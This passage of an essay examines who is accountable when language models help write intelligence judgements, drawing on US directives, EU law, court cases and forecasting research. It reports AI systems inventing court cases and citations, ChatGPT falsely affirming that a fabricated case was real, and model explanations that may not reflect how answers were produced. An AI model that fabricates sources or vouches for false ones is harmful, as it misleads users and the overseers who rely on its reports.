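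The managers' result depends heavily on the measure. Their overall ranking was no better than chance, but their top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most. The best investor's top five raised 50% as much. These percentages depended largely on picking a few big successes, since one project raised about $482,000, more than a third of the total for all 30. An investor who can back only five projects would care more about how much those five raise than about the order of the other 25.

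The neuroscience study and the tournament also combined forecasts differently. Yáñez and colleagues learned the weights from data and used each member's confidence on each question. Csaszar and colleagues merged rankings by simple rules that ignored how sure anyone was about a particular project. They accept that their result doesn't rule out benefits from people and models working together while making a forecast.

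Perhaps more importantly, the investors had no information that the models lacked. Analysts often have such information, for example from a conversation with a rebel commander's aide that appears in no document the model can search. An intelligence service could ask its analysts to write down their own estimate, and how sure they are of it, before they see the model's. This would prevent a fluent answer from influencing the analyst's estimate, and it would build the record the service needs to decide how much weight to give the analyst's estimates and the model's.

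## Who is accountable for a judgement that a model helped to make?

When a model's mistake has led to a court ruling or a refund, the person or organisation that used its output has usually been held responsible. American intelligence agencies have the same principle in their written rules. It works well for errors that someone could have caught by checking, such as an invented citation. It is harder to apply to a forecast, which nobody can check in advance, and it can be unfair to someone who has to approve more machine-written text than anyone could read.

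### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an intelligence analyst, the forum might be a manager, the minister or a parliamentary committee. The forum needs an identifiable person who can give reasons, a record to check those reasons against, and some way to make that person face consequences for a bad judgement.

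Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, an essay that a counterintelligence analyst wrote under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" because they can't attend a foreign government's deliberations or inspect its missiles themselves. For the same reason, the minister can't check most of what the analyst reports about the ceasefire line, and depends on being able to question the analyst. An analyst who passes part of the work to a model delegates it a second time, and the model can meet only some of the requirements:

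| Requirement | What a model can supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone identifiable | A name and a version number | A person the minister can summon |
| Reasons | A written argument with cited sources | Assurance that the argument produced the answer |
| A record | Logs of prompts, documents and outputs; scored forecasts | Nothing essential, if someone keeps the logs |
| Consequences | Retraining or replacement | A career, a licence or money to lose |

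A model has a clear advantage in the third row. It can give numerical judgements on hundreds of questions in a day, and a service can rerun it on the same file to see what it does. Mandel and Barnes needed more than six years of reports to collect their Canadian forecasts. Retraining can also stop a model from repeating a mistake, which is one purpose of consequences. But retraining doesn't compensate anyone for the first mistake, and the prospect of it can't make a model take more care.

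### Sources, assumptions and the look of rigour

The American rules on analysis were written after this delegation had failed badly. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. Directive 203, which contains the scale of probability words described earlier, rests partly on that law. It sets five general standards and nine more specific tradecraft standards, and the Belfer Center (2024) notes that scholars and practitioners regard them as an important advance in making analysis a profession.

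Two of the nine standards matter most when a model writes part of the text. Under the first, ODNI tells analysts to identify the sources behind a judgement and describe what affects their quality, such as the age of the information, the sources' access and motives, and the possibility of deception. Under the second, analysts must distinguish the underlying intelligence, their assumptions, and the judgements they draw from both. If an argument depends on an assumption, the report should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, strongly encourages a statement on the overall strength of the sourcing. Analysts who substantially change the description that came with an intelligence source must indicate the change and give a reason.

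A model can produce text in this form within seconds. Asked who ordered last night's shelling, it might write:

> We assess that the northern commander likely ordered the shelling, based on an intercepted call and a report from a source with good access. We assume that he controls the artillery. If he does not, a local unit may have acted alone.

This invented paragraph names its sources, uses an approved probability word and separates evidence from assumption, but it could still be worthless. The report may place the commander in the area without mentioning an order. The model may have changed the original description, "claims to have access", to "good access". The conclusion may also depend on an unstated assumption, such as that the voice on the call is his.

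The intercepted call and the informant may even be a single source, if the informant heard about the shelling from someone on the call. Suppose the chance that the commander gave the order was 50% before considering the call, and the call is three times as likely if he gave the order as if he didn't. The call raises the chance to 75%. Counting the informant as a second, independent source of the same strength raises it to 90%, although in that case the informant adds no new evidence.

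People also mistake many reports from one source for a body of evidence. The presidential commission on Iraq's weapons found that American intelligence had circulated almost 100 reports from one defector, a fabricator code-named Curveball, and that the estimate's claims about biological weapons rested largely on him.

A careful source statement used to be some evidence that the analyst had read the sources, because it took a long time to write. Once a model can write one without the analyst opening a single document, the reviewer has to check the sources to learn the same thing. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an intelligence unit of the US Air Force's 55th Wing asks how anyone could verify that a model's summary meets Directive 203, given that the model may fabricate sources and give different results for identical inputs. The unit poses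 this as a research question and offers no method.

Testing the substance of each standard separately partly addresses this. A reviewer can check whether the cited report mentions an order. The analyst can check the stated assumption with the grounding test described earlier, by adding a line to the file saying that the commander lost control of the artillery last month and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes.

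### Current American guidance

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, gives the most direct official answer on responsibility. Intelligence personnel "shall remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive with AI's help, and they must be able to review, challenge and reject what it produces. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically, list each model in a central registry, and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. They must also tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.

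Almost none of the directive applies to AI that is free to the public, unmodified, and used lawfully on the same terms as everyone else. This gap matters in everyday work because the labelling rule may not cover an analyst who asks a free chatbot an unclassified question, although Directive 203 still applies to whatever the analyst publishes.

ODNI had already covered citation in a separate standard, signed in December 2024. Federal News Network reports that ODNI used the standard to tell analysts how to cite open and commercial sources, including AI-generated material, and to ask agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. According to Pangea Research, this was the first version of the standard to set citation requirements for AI. Citing a model helps readers see how the text was produced, but it can't replace a citation of the document that supports the claim, because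 the model isn't evidence for the claim.

President Trump changed the framework in June 2026 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which tells agencies to adopt AI faster and rescinds a 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. Directive 505 takes its minimum risk-management practices from NSM-25, so ODNI has to bring them into line with the new policy. The directive's sentence on personal accountability does not depend on NSM-25. Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue rules on governing AI in national security systems, and told agencies to update their own policies afterwards.

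The new memorandum keeps commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. These do not include the accuracy of an assessment. EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to these rights. The criticism has some support in the final section, under which the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, although this clause is standard in presidential directives. Officials answer to their superiors, and a person harmed by a bad assessment gains no new claim against those officials.

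The White House tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This procurement rule could help with accountability, because a record of a model's past forecasts is of little use if the supplier has quietly replaced the model.

Practice is moving faster than these rules. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (April 2026) reported that the CIA had produced an intelligence report with no human involvement. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, expected "AI co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. He stressed that people would still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Under Directive 505, someone at the agency is accountable for such a report, but the general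 rule doesn't specify whether that is the engineer who built the system, the manager who released the report or the analyst who would once have written it. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* lists other unsettled questions, including how much confidence to attach to a machine's findings and how to separate them from human judgement in a finished report. Ellis said that analysts were already experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite machine findings.

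### Who should have checked?

The courts have had more practice at assigning responsibility. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and it produced court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it replied that it was. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the two men supplied purported text of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

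In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan ordered both lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. This applied to LoDuca too, although he had never used the chatbot. The judge also indicated that the outcome might have been quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem as soon as their opponents raised it.

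The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion in June 2025, when it considered two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute. In the other, an £89 million claim against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to make sure people followed it.

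These rulings have not stopped the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By the end of 2025 it held well over 500 cases from around the world, and it has kept growing. Many involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose. The database can't show how often lawyers submit invented material, because it omits filings in which nobody noticed the invention and doesn't count those in which AI caused no trouble.

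The person who reads a model's output does not always have the duty to check it. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling, though another page of the website had the correct policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this a "remarkable submission" and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The chatbot may not have been a large language model, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release and the airline gave no information on how the chatbot worked, but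 the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology.

The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The case never reached a court, but in October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that nobody could trust recommendations made on that basis.

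If the reference list can change without affecting the conclusions, the references may never have supported them, or the conclusions may have rested on other evidence that was sound. A reader can't tell which without a record of how the authors reached their conclusions. Directive 203's sourcing rules are supposed to prevent this problem.

In intelligence work, the analyst's position is close to LoDuca's, since both put their names to research that others will act on. The minister's position is closer to Moffatt's, because a minister who has an intelligence service shouldn't need to verify its footnotes. The service resembles Air Canada and Deloitte, because it chose the tool and supplied the product.

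### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think such cases are misleadingly easy. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts from the traditional view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. Machines that learn can change their behaviour in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict. Matthias concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harms these machines will cause, and that society must either give up such machines or find a way to live with the gap.

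Madeleine Clare Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's operator to the front of a car, which is designed to absorb the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little experience of flying by hand at that altitude had to work out what was happening. Public accounts of both accidents focused on human error. The operators did make mistakes, but the design of each system had left them with little understanding of the situation when they had to take over.

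The usual reply to Matthias is that existing duties are enough. Nobody at the law firm could predict which cases ChatGPT would invent, but Schwartz chose to use it and could have checked them. Employers answer for many of their staff's actions even though they can't predict them all, and Air Canada's defence failed for much the same reason. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to accommodate new technology.

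This reply is convincing about invented citations, because checking them takes minutes, but it is weaker about forecasts. Suppose an analyst passes on a model's estimate that a ceasefire has an 80% chance of holding, and it collapses. A single collapse can't show that the estimate was wrong, let alone that anyone was at fault. The analyst also had nowhere to look up the true probability. But the analyst could control whether to use this model for this kind of question, what to check and how to report the result, so it is fair to demand an explanation of those decisions.

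Elish's objection still holds despite the reply, because even if someone is always responsible under the law, that person may have had no real chance to prevent the error. That depends on how much time, access and authority the person had. An analyst who can't open the model's sources, or whose manager expects approval within a minute, is in much the same position as the pilots Elish describes.

### Judging the process or the outcome

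People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgement or for whether it turned out to be right. Psychologists long favoured accountability for process. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only when people know, before they form a view, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy, cares about their reasoning and hasn't revealed its own opinion. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards that view. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) also found in experiments that accountability for process improved judgement, while accountability for outcomes did not.

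A much longer experiment produced different results. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. All the accountable groups did better than the group with no accountability. Forecasters who answered for outcomes were more accurate than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for process were better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast. The group that answered for both was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

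Time may explain the difference. In a single session, knowing that the result will count adds pressure, but nobody has a chance to learn from the result. Over ten months, forecasters could see which habits worked. Intelligence analysts are in the second situation if their service tells them how their forecasts turned out.

Language models strengthen the case for holding analysts accountable for outcomes as well as process. Under Directive 203, agencies regularly review finished reports against nine standards, which include accuracy as well as sourcing, alternatives and clear argument. But ODNI does not require agencies to score forecasts against events, and a reviewer reading a report mainly sees evidence of process. An analyst can now reach a conclusion and then ask a model to add two alternative hypotheses and a list of indicators, none of which changes the forecast's score. Chang and colleagues'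 forecasters worked before today's models existed, so nobody knows whether process accountability still has its benefits when a model can write the justification.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules answer part of Elish's concern because they place duties on those who build the system and set up the work, as well as on the person overseeing it.

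High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, and many AI systems in medical devices also qualify. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could follow Article 14 but would not have to.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed these duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply to stand-alone uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

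In the meantime, data protection law applies. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the number is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Whoever produced the probability may therefore still be responsible, even if a person signs off on the final decision.

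Article 14 can ensure that a person can override a system, but not that they will know when to. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers of a model's explanations were only slightly better than chance at spotting its wrong answers. The person overseeing a system needs some other source of information, such as the original documents or the system's past results.

### What an intelligence service could record

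Most of what accountability needs could fit on one short form for each important judgement. For the ceasefire, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the ceasefire last until 30 April with fewer than 25 battle deaths? |
| Analyst's estimate before seeing the model's | 60% |
| Model's estimate, with version | 80% |
| Final estimate, with reason for any change | 70%; the model found a monitors' report the analyst had missed |
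| Sources the analyst opened | 6 of 9 |
| Names | The analyst, and the manager who approved the model for this use |

The three estimates will have Brier scores of 0.36, 0.64 and 0.49 if the ceasefire collapses, and 0.16, 0.04 and 0.09 if it holds. One result means little, but a hundred such forms would show whether the model's estimates are more accurate than the analysts' own, and whether analysts who disagree with the model improve on its estimates or make them worse.

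A track record takes time to become informative. Suppose that events to which an analyst gives an 80% chance happen 70% of the time. In 20 independent forecasts, luck alone typically moves the observed share by about 10 percentage points, enough to hide the error. With 80 forecasts, the figure is about 5 points. A model can make 80 forecasts much sooner than an analyst can, but its record applies only to the version tested. Analysts who are scored can be tempted to choose easy questions, so managers should compare people only on questions they all answered. If a low score can end a career, analysts may become too cautious, as the Canadians may have done.

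Source trails are quicker to check. If 5% of the citations in a service's reports are wrong, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one bad one, and checking 59 raises that to 95%. The auditor can confirm in moments that a source exists but must read it to find out whether it supports the claim, and that reading is the best use of the auditor's time.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes a much fuller record, in which AI tools keep a searchable log that others can audit. The log would include the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed, which are usually left out of the report. It would be valuable for what software records automatically, such as which documents the model retrieved and when the analyst changed the estimate. A model's own account of why it preferred one hypothesis deserves less trust, as the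 earlier evidence on models' explanations suggests.

The names on the form are easy to collect and are the easiest part to misuse. An analyst who approves 60 machine-written summaries in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If each summary has ten citations, spending 48 seconds checking each one leaves no time to think about the conclusion. Putting that analyst's name on every summary would give the service someone to blame without improving the advice to the minister. The form should also name the manager, because the manager decides how many summaries an analyst has to approve in a day.
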